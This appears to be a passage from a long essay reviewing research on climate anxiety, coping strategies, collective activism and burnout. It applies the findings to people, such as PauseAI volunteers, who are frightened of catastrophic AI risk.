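In *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents*, Ojala (2013) repeated the exercise with 321 adolescents, whose average age was about 17. The table gives the correlations in both studies. "Negative feeling" means anxious and depressive feelings in general during the past week, and "efficacy" means the belief that one can help with climate change, alone or with others.

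| | Problem-focused | Meaning-focused | Playing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feeling, age 12 | 0.19 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Negative feeling, adolescents | 0.18 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Efficacy, age 12 | 0.51 | 0.43 | −0.39 |
| Efficacy, adolescents | 0.55 | 0.42 | −0.36 |
| Environmental behaviour, age 12 | 0.70 | 0.29 | −0.38 |
| Environmental behaviour, adolescents | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.49 |

Young people who used more problem-focused coping did more for the environment and felt more able to help, but they also felt worse in general. The link with negative feeling was small. Among the 12-year-olds, the correlation was 0.19, so problem-focused coping explained less than 4% of the variation in negative feeling. The link disappeared when Ojala controlled for how much each child worried about climate change.

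Meaning-focused coping was also associated with a greater sense of efficacy and more action, but not with more negative feelings. In both age groups, those who used it more had somewhat higher life satisfaction and more positive feelings. But 12-year-olds who played down the threat had no more negative feelings than those who used meaning-focused coping. *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents* reports a correlation of 0.33 between meaning-focused coping and worry about the climate. Adolescents who cope this way seem to have better lives even though they worry more.

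The most important result is that problem-focused coping was linked to negative feeling mainly among 12-year-olds who used little meaning-focused coping. In that group, each additional standard deviation of problem-focused coping went with about 0.44 standard deviations more negative feeling. Among children who used a lot of meaning-focused coping, the figure was 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. In Ojala's regression, children who did a lot of problem-focused coping but little meaning-focused coping are roughly 0.7 standard deviations above average in negative feeling, while children with any of the other three combinations are slightly below average. Syropoulos and colleagues report that the adolescent study found a similar buffering effect.

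The interaction between the two kinds of coping explains only about 4% of the differences in negative feeling, and the whole model explains 11%. Both studies are correlational, and each measured its participants only once. Ojala offers two explanations for the link between problem-focused coping and negative feeling. Looking for solutions may make children worry, especially as they have little control even over their own households. Or generally anxious children may also worry about the climate, and look for solutions because they are worried. A cheerful temperament or a happy home could also explain why some children have both more hope and less distress.

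The problem-focused items also involve very little action. A child can get the top score by thinking, searching and talking. Ojala (2025), in the lecture slides *Psychology and Climate*, calls this "cognitive" problem-focused coping. The closest equivalent for AI is someone who spends evenings reading about what could be done, rather than handing out flyers. But the children who scored high on these items usually acted more too, so we can't tell from the studies whether the thinking or the action was linked to the bad mood.

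A Finnish study helps with both problems because it measured adolescents' environmental actions and did so repeatedly. The University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents* reports that those who had been doing more than usual later became more distressed about the climate. Those who had been more distressed than usual did less than usual a year later. This supports Ojala's first explanation over her second, and it is evidence against the idea that action by itself cures despair, at least for teenagers and the climate.

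Who people worry about also matters. *Climate-change worry among two cohorts of late adolescents* (Wullenkord and Ojala, 2023) separated worry about oneself and people close by from worry about the wider world. The first kind was more strongly linked to mental wellbeing, and the second to environmental behaviour. If worry about AI follows the same pattern, a parent who worries about their own children may suffer more than someone who worries about humanity in general, and may be no more likely to campaign.

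### Students, a film and an art class

The young people most like newcomers to AI safety are probably those training for a career working on the problem that frightens them. Daeninck, Kioupi and Vercammen (2023), in *Climate anxiety, coping strategies and planning for the future*, gave Ojala's coping questionnaire to 249 students on environmental degrees in the UK and 224 on other degrees. They also measured climate anxiety by asking how far thoughts and feelings about the climate interfered with the students' thinking and daily lives. The environmental students scored higher on climate anxiety, averaging 27 against 21 on a scale from 13 to 65, although they used all three kinds of coping more.

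Problem-focused coping was again associated with more anxiety, with a correlation of 0.33 among environmental students and 0.55 among students on other degrees. Meaning-focused coping had almost no relation to anxiety in either group. Playing down the threat was associated with less anxiety only among students on other degrees, perhaps because environmental students find it hard to forget a danger they study throughout their coursework. People who read about AI risk all day may have the same difficulty.

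These results are compatible with Ojala's. Her buffering effect concerned general mood and the combination of two kinds of coping. Daeninck and colleagues did not measure wellbeing, and they suggest that coping may support it without reducing climate anxiety. But their study gives newcomers no reason to expect that a sense of meaning will make the danger itself less frightening.

A few experiments can now separate cause from effect. In *Identifying coping strategies that regulate negative climate emotions without reducing pro-environmental behavior*, Dreissigacker, Michal and colleagues (2026) showed 313 people a film that made them feel bad about the climate. They then randomly assigned each person to meaning-focused coping, acceptance or distraction. Afterwards, everyone could do a task for the environment that took real time and effort.

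Negative feeling fell in all three groups, and distraction reduced it most. Some of the fall may have happened because the film's effect faded, since there was no comparison group with nothing to do afterward. People who still felt bad were more likely to take up the task, which suggests that soothing a campaign's members too well makes them less likely to act. But the meaning group was more likely to take it up than the other two groups, even after the researchers allowed for how bad people felt. Meaning-focused coping also raised positive feeling more than acceptance or distraction did, although the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

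This is the best evidence so far that meaning-focused coping can cause people to act, and it fits Folkman's idea that positive emotion sustains effort. But the evidence comes from a single sitting, and a person frightened of AI needs a way of coping that still works after years of bad news.

Action can produce positive emotions as well as result from them. In *A glimmer of hope*, Zeier, Lange and colleagues (2025) found that acting for the environment increased people's positive emotions after they had confronted an environmental threat. An activist could therefore feel happier after a day's work and still, as in the Finnish study, grow more worried over the year.

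Teaching people to find meaning may be difficult. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* (Léger-Goodes, Herba and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 87 Canadian schoolchildren. Two classes spent about an hour a week for seven weeks making art about the climate and discussing themes such as hope, beauty and responsibility, while two other classes waited their turn. The average score for meaning-focused coping in the art classes was 3.63 out of 5 both before and after the programme. Their anxiety about the climate fell, but by about as much as in the classes that were still waiting. The trial was small, the children weren't very anxious to begin with, and pupils in the same school may have talked to one another. The researchers also think that seven weeks may be too short for meaning to develop.

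### Two people at one protest

Clara and Daniel are protesting outside an AI company's office, asking it to halt a training run. Both are using problem-focused coping. Clara is there because she thinks this protest will work. For Daniel, protesting is also meaning-focused coping. He hopes it will work, but he would be there anyway because he thinks that someone who believes the danger is real should say so in public.

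The company ignores them and finishes the run. Clara had been happier than Daniel that week because she expected to win. Now her original fear is back, and she knows her best idea failed. She may quit, or she may work out that the company was never going to listen to 40 people with banners and start writing to legislators instead. Daniel is sad about the result, but he still has his reason for going, and he signs up for the next protest. After four more defeats he is still going and hasn't asked whether the protests do any good.

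If the protest had succeeded, Clara would have felt far more relief than Daniel. Her way of coping suits a campaign that wins fairly often, and his suits one that mostly loses.

Ojala's questionnaire would give misleading scores for both Clara and Daniel. Most of the six items on meaning-focused coping measure trust that other people will deal with the problem, or confidence that it can be solved. None measures whether respondents think the effort is worthwhile even if it fails. In the week before the protest, Clara believes people can fix the problem and is pleased that so many have started to take it seriously, so she scores high. Daniel scores low because he expects to lose, although he is the one who resembles Folkman's caregivers.

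The protective effect that Ojala found may therefore come partly from expecting things to turn out well. Among the 12-year-olds, meaning-focused coping correlated with optimism about climate change (r = 0.61). Optimism by itself gave the same protection. Problem-focused coping was associated with more negative feeling among pessimistic children but had virtually no relation to it among optimistic ones.

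Ojala's separate measure of purpose in life is closer to what Daniel has. It covers whether a child has found a purpose, how much it matters to them, and whether they belong to an organisation that serves it. Problem-focused coping clearly predicted negative feeling among children with little sense of purpose, but did so weakly or not at all among those with a strong one. This is encouraging for Daniel, but among children who did little problem-focused coping, those with more purpose felt worse. Ojala thinks this may be a chance result, though it could also mean that caring deeply about a cause is painful for someone who isn't doing anything about it.

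### Useless work and expected disaster

One objection to meaning-focused coping is that it can keep people doing work that doesn't help. If Daniel feels the same whether or not the protests achieve anything, he could spend ten years on protests that achieve nothing. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* reports that climate scientists stay engaged partly by finding their work fascinating. AI researchers could likewise be fascinated by a problem whose solution would make nobody safer.

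Whether this happens depends on what the person values. If Daniel values taking a public stand, a protest that achieves nothing serves that value as well as any other. If he values protecting people, learning that the protests protect nobody gives him a reason to stop, but not to be ashamed of having tried. Folkman describes revising goals as part of meaning-focused coping, and the caregivers she studied didn't cling to one plan. A man who kept trying to cure his partner out of devotion, when he could have been making him comfortable, would have been coping badly by her standards.

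Daniel can also separate his commitment from his tactics. He might decide in advance that if six protests bring no response from a journalist, legislator or employee of the company, he will try something else. He can then fail six times without becoming discouraged and still learn what Clara learned from one failure. In the film experiment, finding meaning led to more effort than acceptance or distraction did, which offers some reassurance that it doesn't make people complacent. But the researchers had chosen the task, so the result can't show that people who find meaning in their work choose useful work.

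The other difficulty is that some people think disaster is likely. The PauseAI volunteer, who expects that everyone will probably die soon, could not honestly agree that "we can fix all problems". Ojala recommends that teachers encourage problem-solving, trust and optimism, but avoid naive trust and unrealistic optimism. That works for a teacher who thinks the optimism is justified. Offering the volunteer the same comfort would mean asking them to give up a belief about AI in order to feel better, which is close to denial. Expecting the worst may itself be a way of coping. Hill Harding (2025) analysed how 823 students coped with climate change and counted "doomist thinking and behaviour" as one of four main strategies, separate from seeking support and meaning.

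This is a serious problem for Ojala's scale but much less of one for Folkman's idea. The caregivers knew their partners were dying, so confidence in a cure can't have sustained them. Meaning-focused coping must therefore be possible for people who expect to lose. A questionnaire for people frightened of AI would need items a pessimist could endorse, such as "I am glad to be someone who tries".

The comparison with the caregivers has limits. A caregiver could make his partner comfortable and see that it had worked, but a campaigner may go years without seeing any result. The caregivers could also expect someone to remember what they did. Syropoulos and colleagues found that people with strong concern for future generations cope more constructively with climate change partly because they care about their legacy. That source of meaning is weaker for someone who expects no future generations.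 "Radical hope", which Malboeuf-Hurtubise and colleagues recommend for young people anxious about the climate, has the same limitation. It requires less evidence than optimism because it means hoping for a good future without being able to say what it will look like, but it still depends on there being a future.

Some sources of meaning don't depend on whether humanity has a future. A volunteer who sits up with a frightened friend gives that friend a better night, whatever happens to the world ten years later. *Another Way to Be Okay* relies on sources of this kind. Few people are certain of disaster, either. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 60% also thinks there is a 40% chance that people will be around to benefit from that person's work.

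## Whether collective action lowers distress: studies of climate activists

Ojala's questionnaire mostly measured thinking and talking about what to do, but PauseAI members march, lobby or organise with other people. Climate activists are a better comparison because they do much the same things.

Most research on climate distress consists of one-off surveys. *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* (Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz, 2026) reviews 51 studies of people under 25, 41 of which surveyed each participant only once. Such surveys can show whether activists are more or less distressed than other people, but not whether activism causes the difference.

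### Feeling powerful and still afraid

Empowerment is the feeling, after a meeting or a march, that people can achieve more together than they had thought. Relief is a fall in distress, and a person can have either without the other. An organiser who expects 200 people at a rally and gets 2,000 will probably feel powerful that evening, but may be just as frightened of the danger as before.

A young British activist kept a journal for *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026). The activist wrote of feeling "more empowered and involved, but also ever more daunted" by how much had to happen.

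Surveys find the same combination of empowerment and pessimism. L'Engle, Sahoo and colleagues questioned 521 students at a university in northern California for *Hope and Fear* (2026). Of these, 68% agreed that connecting with like-minded people around climate change had helped them feel empowered, and 61% agreed that humanity is doomed, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both.

In the same survey, 57% of respondents said that addressing climate change or environmental damage helped them cope with their distress. This is weak evidence that activism helps, because many of them were probably thinking of their shopping choices. Only 25% of respondents reported joining climate protests, while 72% had chosen not to buy certain products.

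*Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* (Acquadro Maran, Innocenti and Begotti, 2026) compared people who had done at least three of seven kinds of activism in the past year, such as protesting or contacting officials, with people who had done fewer. The 127 more engaged people had more confidence in what young people can achieve together, averaging 19.7 against 18.1 on a scale from 5 to 25. They also worried more about the climate, averaging 39.0 against 34.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and their general wellbeing was a little lower, at 14.7 against 16.4 out of 25.

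### An apparent buffer against depression

The survey people most often cite in favour of activism is about depression. In *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (2022), Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues asked 284 students at US universities in late 2020 about climate anxiety, symptoms of depression and general anxiety, individual action such as recycling, and collective action such as joining a protest or organising a petition.

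Schwartz and colleagues wanted to know whether depression rises less steeply with climate anxiety among people who take action. This would be an example of moderation, in which the strength of the link between two things depends on a third. Seat belts, for instance, moderate the link between crash speed and injury, because injuries get worse with speed for everyone, but less steeply for people wearing a belt.

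The link between climate distress and depressive symptoms was weaker among students who had taken more collective action. The researchers scored how far climate change disturbed each student's thoughts and feelings, for example through rumination or bad sleep, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among students who had done little activism, each extra point was associated with 3.3 more points of depressive symptoms, on a scale that runs to 24. The increase was 2.1 points among students who had done an average amount and 0.9 among the most active, and this last figure could easily be due to chance. Individual action made no such difference.

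Activism correlated at almost 0.5 with both of the study's measures of climate anxiety, so the more active students tended to be considerably more anxious about the climate. Activism had no significant correlation with depression or general anxiety. The possible benefit is limited to students who are already anxious about the climate, who may be less likely to be depressed as well if they are also activists.

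Even that result is fragile. Schwartz and colleagues ran eight tests, covering two measures of climate anxiety, two kinds of symptoms and two kinds of action. Only one was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.037, and it explained an extra 1.3% of the variation in depressive symptoms. If action made no difference and the eight tests were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold about a third of the time.

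The timing is also odd. Because the pandemic had stopped many kinds of protest, the researchers asked students about their activism in the year before it began, but about their symptoms over the previous two weeks. If activism was protecting these students, the protection lasted for months after much of the activity stopped. That is possible, since friendships and a sense of purpose can outlast a campaign, but people who recommend taking action don't usually mean this.

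One positive result out of eight, from a survey that questioned each student once, is far too little evidence to support collective activism as a treatment, though Sarah Lowe, one of the researchers, suggested in the Yale Daily News article *Yale researchers find collective activism can be a buffer for ecoanxiety* that it could serve as one. The researchers are more careful in their paper, where they point out that distressed students may simply have less capacity to join in.

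### Surveys in which activists felt worse

Thomson and Roach (2023) surveyed 327 people in eastern Canada, most of them students, for *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*. Those who took more collective action tended to have more symptoms of depression (a correlation of 0.29), anxiety (0.27) and stress (0.27). Individual action, such as repairing things instead of replacing them, was almost uncorrelated with all three, and was associated with slightly less distress once the researchers controlled for climate anxiety and other variables.

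Thomson and Roach set out to repeat an Australian study that had found the same contrast after a severe bushfire season. Their own region had largely escaped extreme weather, so living through a recent disaster can't explain why collective action was associated with distress in both places. They suggest that anger and guilt often drive people to collective action, while more pleasant feelings tend to accompany individual action.

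These results and the finding about depression could both be true. Thomson and Roach asked whether people who take collective action are more distressed on average, while Schwartz and colleagues asked whether depression rises less with climate anxiety among them. Activists could be more distressed than other people on average and still cope better than non-activists who are equally anxious about the climate. But the Canadian and Australian results make it hard to tell a newcomer that activists are happier as a group.

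### What happens when frightened people join

A campaign could help its members a lot and still look harmful in a survey, because very worried people may be more likely to join. In a group of 1,000 people, 200 might be very worried about some danger and 800 only slightly worried. If a campaign recruits 60 of the very worried people and 40 of the others, then before it has affected anyone, 60% of its members are very worried, compared with about 16% of non-members.

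If the campaign then calms 20 of those 60, it has helped a third of its most worried members, but 40% of all its members are still very worried, compared with 16% of everyone else. A researcher who surveyed both groups at this point would find that activism is correlated with worry.

The same kind of sorting could also make activism appear to protect anxious people from depression when it has no effect. Suppose that activism does not affect depression, and that 40 of 100 students who are anxious about the climate are depressed. Because depression reduces energy, only 4 of those 40 become activists, compared with 24 of the other 60. Then 4 of the 28 activists (14%) are depressed, compared with 36 of the 72 students who did not become activists (50%).

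There is some evidence that fear comes before activism. *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change* reports interviews with young people in France and the US. Those who saw themselves as activists seemed more likely to describe symptoms of anxiety, often after a turning point when they became acutely aware of the crisis. One 16-year-old remembered a sense of dread in middle school. These are memories, and activists may have learned to tell their story this way, but the PauseAI volunteer's fear also came before activism.

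The frightened people who join aren't necessarily fearful in general. In the Italian survey, the more and less engaged groups had almost the same scores for neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. But Acquadro Maran and colleagues measured it with only two questions, so they could have missed a modest difference.

Fear doesn't always lead to activism. In *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026) treat anxiety as a possible motive for activism and mention an earlier survey in which the two were associated in 12 of 32 countries. They also cite an Australian survey in which people who felt more anxious or afraid took less collective action. A frightened person may join a protest or stop reading the news, and studies of activists won't include people who do the latter.

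### A year with British activists

To find out which comes first, researchers have to survey the same people more than once. Thompson and colleagues did this in the EnvironMental Action study, with 241 people in the UK aged 16 to 35. At the first survey, in early 2024, 151 described themselves as environmental activists (who push for social and political change), environmental volunteers (who look after particular places), or both. The other 90 were neither. The researchers repeated the survey after six and twelve months.

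They measured wellbeing, social connectedness, hope about the climate, and general distress, meaning ordinary symptoms of depression and anxiety. They also measured climate distress, which covers anger, sadness and anxiety about the climate, and climate impairment, which is how far thoughts about the climate interfere with health, sleep, work and relationships.

The table shows the gap between the active group and the general group, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean the active group scored higher. All the figures allow for differences in age, gender, income, ethnicity and parents' education, and those in every column except the first also allow for differences in scores at the earlier survey. If an interval includes zero, there may be no difference.

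| | At the start | Start to 6 months | 6 to 12 months | Start to 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 1.88 (0.52 to 3.25) | 5.61 (4.10 to 7.12) | 2.72 (0.52 to 4.91) | 2.24 (0.01 to 4.46) |
| General distress | 0.93 (−1.48 to 3.34) | −3.74 (−7.12 to −0.38) | −2.28 (−6.88 to 2.32) | −1.14 (−6.22 to 3.94) |
| Social connectedness | 1.57 (−0.98 to 4.11) | 6.42 (2.88 to 9.96) | 0.65 (−4.02 to 5.31) | −0.19 (−5.13 to 4.74) |
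| Climate hope | 1.76 (−1.96 to 5.48) | 11.09 (7.05 to 15.14) | −4.62 (−9.28 to 0.05) | 1.90 (−5.39 to 9.20) |
| Climate distress | 1.62 (−1.38 to 4.63) | 5.38 (1.37 to 9.39) | −5.37 (−10.33 to −0.41) | −4.21 (−10.24 to 1.82) |
| Climate impairment | 2.74 (1.47 to 4.01) | −0.71 (−2.97 to 1.56) | −2.94 (−6.14 to 0.25) | −5.52 (−8.78 to −2.26) |
| Climate distress and impairment combined | 4.36 (0.57 to 8.12) | 5.15 (−0.56 to 10.86) | −8.65 (−14.97 to −2.33) | −7.94 (−15.57 to −0.31) |

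At the start, the active group had better wellbeing than the general group but more climate distress, mainly impairment. By the middle of the year, the active group's lead in wellbeing, connectedness and hope had grown. Its members had less general distress than comparable people in the general group, but more climate distress.

Over the same six months, the gap in general anxiety and depression and the gap in distress about climate change moved in opposite directions. A researcher using only a general questionnaire would have concluded that activism calms people, while one asking only about the climate would have concluded that it upsets them.

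In the second half of the year, climate distress in the active group fell back relative to the general group. By the end of the year, the active group's combined score for distress and impairment was 7.94 points lower than that of people in the general group who had started at the same level. This is the best evidence that collective action eventually relieves some of the fear of a global danger.

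Most of the clear improvement over the year, however, was in impairment. Climate distress itself fell by 4.21 points, but neither that drop nor the change in general distress was statistically significant. By the end, the activists may have been about as angry, sad and anxious about the climate as they would have been otherwise, but less likely to lose sleep or fall behind at work because of it. That benefit would be welcome to someone who can't sleep for thinking about extinction, but "action is the antidote to anxiety" implies that the anxiety itself eases.

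The changes in the three columns don't add up, because each column compares people whose scores were equal at a different point, and the number of people with usable answers varied from 94 to 150. This matters most for wellbeing, where the active group led by 5.61 points at six months but by only 2.24 points over the whole year, with an interval that almost reaches zero.

Activists and volunteers both gained wellbeing, connectedness and hope in the first six months. The activists also had lower general distress but higher climate distress, while the volunteers had neither change. By the end of the year, both groups had better wellbeing and less climate distress, impairment, or both. People who campaign on AI are much more like the activists than the volunteers.

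### Reasons to doubt the relief

Everyone in the active group was already active when the study began, so the study can't show what happens to a frightened person who joins a campaign. In the table, "six months" refers to the summer of 2024, not six months after someone joined. The study would have missed any brief relief or panic that followed joining.

This also makes the large gains at six months puzzling. At the first survey, these people's lead in wellbeing was only 1.88 points, however long they had already been active. It is hard to see why another six months of the same activity would add about three times as much.

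The season might partly explain the gains in connectedness and hope. Environmental volunteers work outdoors, which is more pleasant in July than in January, and activists hold many of their events in summer. The gains had disappeared by the following January, which fits this explanation. Thompson and colleagues are similarly cautious about the rise in climate distress, because the summer survey came during the hottest year on record, when British activists were in the news for facing long prison sentences. They don't conclude that every activist will be more distressed after six months.

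The participants chose their own group, and the groups differed in more than their activism. White people made up 81% of the active group and 44% of the general group. Household incomes were below £20,000 for 7% of the active group and 21% of the general group. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but people who become activists probably also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how many friends or how much free time they have.

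Thompson and colleagues calculated that such a hidden difference could explain away their significant results only if it made both being active and having the better outcome at least 2.3 times as likely, which they find reassuring. But a much weaker difference could make some of the results uncertain without removing the effect entirely. The interval for the main twelve-month result already extends to −0.31, so very little would push it past zero.

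Many participants also dropped out. The second survey had 159 respondents and the third had 127, just over half the original number. The researchers gave extra weight to respondents who resembled the dropouts in characteristics such as age, income and group. This weighting can't correct for an activist who became miserable in the spring, left the movement and stopped answering emails, because their January answers would look like those of people who stayed.

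The table contains 28 comparisons, and the researchers didn't adjust for making so many. One or two would probably pass the usual threshold by chance. The six-month results for wellbeing, connectedness and hope are too strong to be due to chance, but several of the twelve-month results only just passed.

A trial with a waiting list would solve most of these problems. A campaign with more applicants than it can train could choose at random who starts now and who starts in six months, and ask both groups how distressed they feel in the meantime. Some campaigners would object to making willing volunteers wait that long, especially if they think time is short.

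The Finnish study of adolescents has a different weakness, since it covers everyday environmental actions as well as collective ones. But it compared each teenager with their own usual level, so fixed differences between activists and other people can't explain why distress rose after the teenagers did more. Thompson and colleagues also found that distress rose in the first half of the year they studied, but it fell in the second half. Anyone who tells newcomers to expect that later fall is relying on one small study.

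### Company and hope did not bring the relief

Activists often say that being with other activists helps. One person in Thompson and colleagues' focus groups said that being in a group where nobody has to argue about the problem "brings me a lot of hope and calm". Another thought that as people get more involved, dread and anger "start to fade a little bit" and a kind of shared lightness replaces them. Only eight of the participants in the focus groups and journals were activists or volunteers, but it is plausible that the company helps, and this would explain why fear falls after a year.

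The researchers tested this with a mediation analysis, which divides the difference between two groups into a part explained by an intermediate step and a part that isn't. Here the intermediate steps were changes in connectedness and hope during the first six months.

Being in the active group was associated with a gain in connectedness, but contrary to expectation, that gain was associated with more climate distress and impairment later. This path added 4.13 points to the combined score (interval 1.67 to 7.16). Everything else about being active lowered the score by 10.39 points, leaving an overall reduction of 6.26. The path through hope added more than the path through connectedness, at 9.67 points (3.25 to 15.83).

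Making friends and becoming hopeful therefore don't explain why the active group felt calmer about the climate. On these figures, they would have felt more relief without the gains in company and hope. This may be because close friends in a movement keep the subject in each other's minds, and because people who hope to win have more to be disappointed about, but these explanations are guesses. The result may not hold up in a larger study, since only 96 people contributed to the analysis of connectedness and 74 to the analysis of hope.

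Company did help the activists' wellbeing, as they believed. Connectedness accounted for 13% of the active group's advantage, and the figure for hope was similar but not statistically significant. Activists can enjoy their friends without being any less frightened. If so, their own explanation of why they feel better about the danger may be partly wrong.

The cause of the relief is unclear. The activists might have become used to the danger, learned when to stop working, or come to feel that they were doing their share. Some of these changes would also happen to a worried person who never joined anything.

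The interviews do suggest one difference in how activists think. Both groups traced climate change to governments, companies and the economic system. People who weren't active saw this as a reason to feel powerless, and one said that small local efforts do little compared with a big oil company. The activists thought the same connections gave them more ways to press for change. Psychologists expect collective action to produce this kind of empowerment, but it may also be part of what leads someone to become an activist.

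### Experiments with letters and videos

The best-known experiment on activism, which was about cafeteria food, is one of three studies that Malte Klar and the psychologist Tim Kasser published in 2009. Kasser describes the studies in Truthout's *Making a Difference Makes You Happy*.

The first two studies surveyed 344 students and 718 adults. People who scored higher on activism reported more pleasant emotions, greater satisfaction with life and a stronger sense of freedom, competence and connection. Of the politically active adults, 28% reached the highest level of wellbeing, compared with 18% of the others. However, activism that risks arrest or injury had no consistent link to wellbeing.

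In their experiment, Klar and Kasser had students write to the head of their college's dining services, some arguing for more ethical food and the others asking for tastier food and more choice. Jarrett (2009), in *Political activism is good for you*, reports that 112 students took part in the activist task. Afterwards they felt more energised and alive than the students who had written about taste, though they were no happier by broader measures. The students writing about taste said they felt more strongly about their subject, so the difference wasn't simply due to the activists having a more exciting assignment. Kasser told Pacific Standard, in *Get Politically Engaged, Get Happy?*, that he hadn't expected the experiment to work at all.

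This is good evidence that a small political act can briefly raise energy, but it doesn't show whether activism reduces fear, because the participants weren't afraid of the cafeteria. Klar and Kasser nevertheless suggested that activist groups might use their results to recruit a broader range of people. A group that did so could honestly tell newcomers that activism may briefly give them more energy, but the results wouldn't support a promise of better sleep.

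*Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* (Benoit, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a weaker treatment, which did measure anxiety about climate change. The researchers randomly assigned 1,039 American teenagers to watch one of three videos, each under two minutes long and performed by the same 16-year-old actor. In one, she described what she and others had done about the climate, such as getting the mayor to add bike lanes. In another, she was defeatist, and in the third she talked about a book she liked.

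In this experiment, the can-do video made viewers feel more hopeful and more able to help, as they rated themselves on a scale from 0 to 100. But again, feeling more able to help didn't go with feeling less afraid, since the video reduced climate anxiety no more than the book video did. It also didn't make viewers more likely to say that they would act.

The viewers only watched someone else talk about taking action, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of campaigning for a year. It is more relevant to recruitment videos and speeches. A frightened teenager who watches a cheerful activist may come to believe that people can do something, but be no calmer and no more likely to sign up.

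On this trial's main measure of hope, the defeatist video did as well as the can-do one, and both did better than the book video. Thompson and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they cite the trial as evidence that climate messages without a course of action lower hope and raise anxiety.

### Antinuclear activists

In some ways, nuclear war is more like an AI catastrophe than climate change is. It could come suddenly and kill most people alive, and campaigners can work for decades without knowing whether the danger has gone down. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, contrasts the average citizen with antinuclear activists and survivalists, who both act on the threat.

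The survivalist is a useful addition because studies of climate activists have no comparable group. Stocking a shelter and lobbying for disarmament are both problem-focused coping, but the survivalist has far more control over whether the job gets done. By the goodness-of-fit hypothesis, the survivalist should feel better than the lobbyist. Comparing the two at a single point in time couldn't show this, though, because people who build shelters may have felt differently about the danger to begin with.

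### From the climate to AI

Some of what happens to climate activists should also happen to people who campaign on AI, because it doesn't depend on the issue. Activists spend more time on their issue, and several in Thompson and colleagues' study said that learning more about it could increase their distress. A PauseAI volunteer who prepares to meet a legislator has to read about the same dangers that frightened them. Frightened people are also more likely to notice a campaign against the thing they fear, so surveys of AI activists will probably find a lot of fear whether or not activism helps.

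The gains in wellbeing should carry over fairly well to AI activism too, since people can find friends and a purpose in almost any campaign. But while a climate activist in a British city can usually choose among several groups, someone frightened of AI may live hundreds of miles from the nearest meeting. One PauseAI volunteer's state had no group until they founded one. An online chat may provide some of the same company, though this volunteer's anxiety was getting worse during their first year with PauseAI, which was online.

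The benefits of contact with nature don't carry over to AI activism. The environmental volunteers spent time in the places they were trying to protect, and feeling close to nature was one of the things they valued most. Being outdoors may account for part of their improved wellbeing, apart from any sense of fighting climate change. An AI campaigner could go for a walk after a meeting, but any benefit from being outdoors would come from the walk rather than the campaigning.

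Environmental volunteering also consists largely of local tasks that people can finish. Ten people who spend a day planting trees can see the result, and the trees do some good even if every other effort against climate change fails. Few tasks in AI campaigning are like this. A person can hand out 300 flyers or finish a letter, but the value of that work depends almost entirely on what legislators and companies do next.

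Partial success is also easier to see with the climate. Warming comes in degrees, so a campaign that shuts one coal plant has prevented a little of the harm, and its members can look up roughly how much. Some harms from AI also come in degrees, but human extinction either happens or doesn't. If an AI safety law passes, supporters may believe that it lowered the risk from 20% to 19%, but they have no measurement that would confirm it. They can still celebrate the law. When a legislator whom the PauseAI volunteer had met introduced a bill on AI transparency, that visible result probably did as much for morale as a new bike lane would. It is much less certain that such a result would also make someone less afraid of extinction.

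Time may be the most important difference between climate activists and people worried about AI. In Thompson and colleagues' study, distress rose in the first half of the year, and any relief came in the second. Climate activists can expect to work on the problem for decades, so six bad months are a small part of it. Someone who thinks that AI could kill everyone within five years would spend a tenth of that time more distressed than before, in the hope of feeling better afterwards. New AI systems would also keep coming out while they waited, and the summer of heat and prison sentences suggests that a run of bad news can strongly affect people who follow a danger closely.

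## Burnout among activists

Thompson and colleagues followed British activists for a year, which may be too short to show any long-term harm from campaigning. For *Remaining in or leaving climate activism*, Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 former members of the Swedish branch of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that uses peaceful lawbreaking to draw attention. They had been active for 1.4 years on average before quitting, and some gave exhaustion as a reason. Research on activist burnout covers people campaigning on issues other than AI, mainly climate, human rights and animal rights, so applying it to AI campaigners is an inference.

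### Telling burnout from other troubles

The psychologist Christina Maslach described burnout in three dimensions: exhaustion, cynicism or detachment about the work and the people in it, and the loss of any sense of accomplishment. Burnout comes from prolonged strain in a role, which distinguishes it from other reasons for feeling low.

Suppose five members of a campaign stop answering its messages in the same month. Nadia has run three events in a fortnight. She sleeps through most of a weekend and is back on Monday, so she was just tired. Omar has lost interest in football, food and seeing his children as well as the campaign, which suggests depression. Grace keeps crying about a forecast she read, although she still believes in the work and thinks she is good at it. She is grieving over the threat. Petr has looked at the campaign's results, decided he could do more good at a think tank,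 and feels fine about it.

Only Irene is burned out. She has dreaded meetings since the spring, makes sour jokes about the other volunteers, and thinks her two years there achieved nothing. A week off didn't help, but she still enjoys her choir.

Real cases are harder to classify. *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* (Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka, 2025) describes a man it calls Beppo, who came back from a holiday rested, worked for one day, and had no energy left that evening. That looks like burnout, but he had also come to doubt that confrontational protest was right for him, which looks more like Petr's reasoned decision. Beppo thought the two were connected. His conviction had offset the pressure, and as it shrank he could no longer bear the stress. A burned-out person's doubts about a campaign may therefore be a symptom of burnout, or correct, or both.

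Researchers who study activists often define burnout by its result. Gorski, Lopresti-Goodman and Rising describe it as a condition in which accumulated stress from activism forces once-committed people to cut back or stop. Driscoll (2020) treats it as a way of dropping out that is less voluntary than most. These definitions exclude Petr, but they also exclude anyone who is worn out and keeps going.

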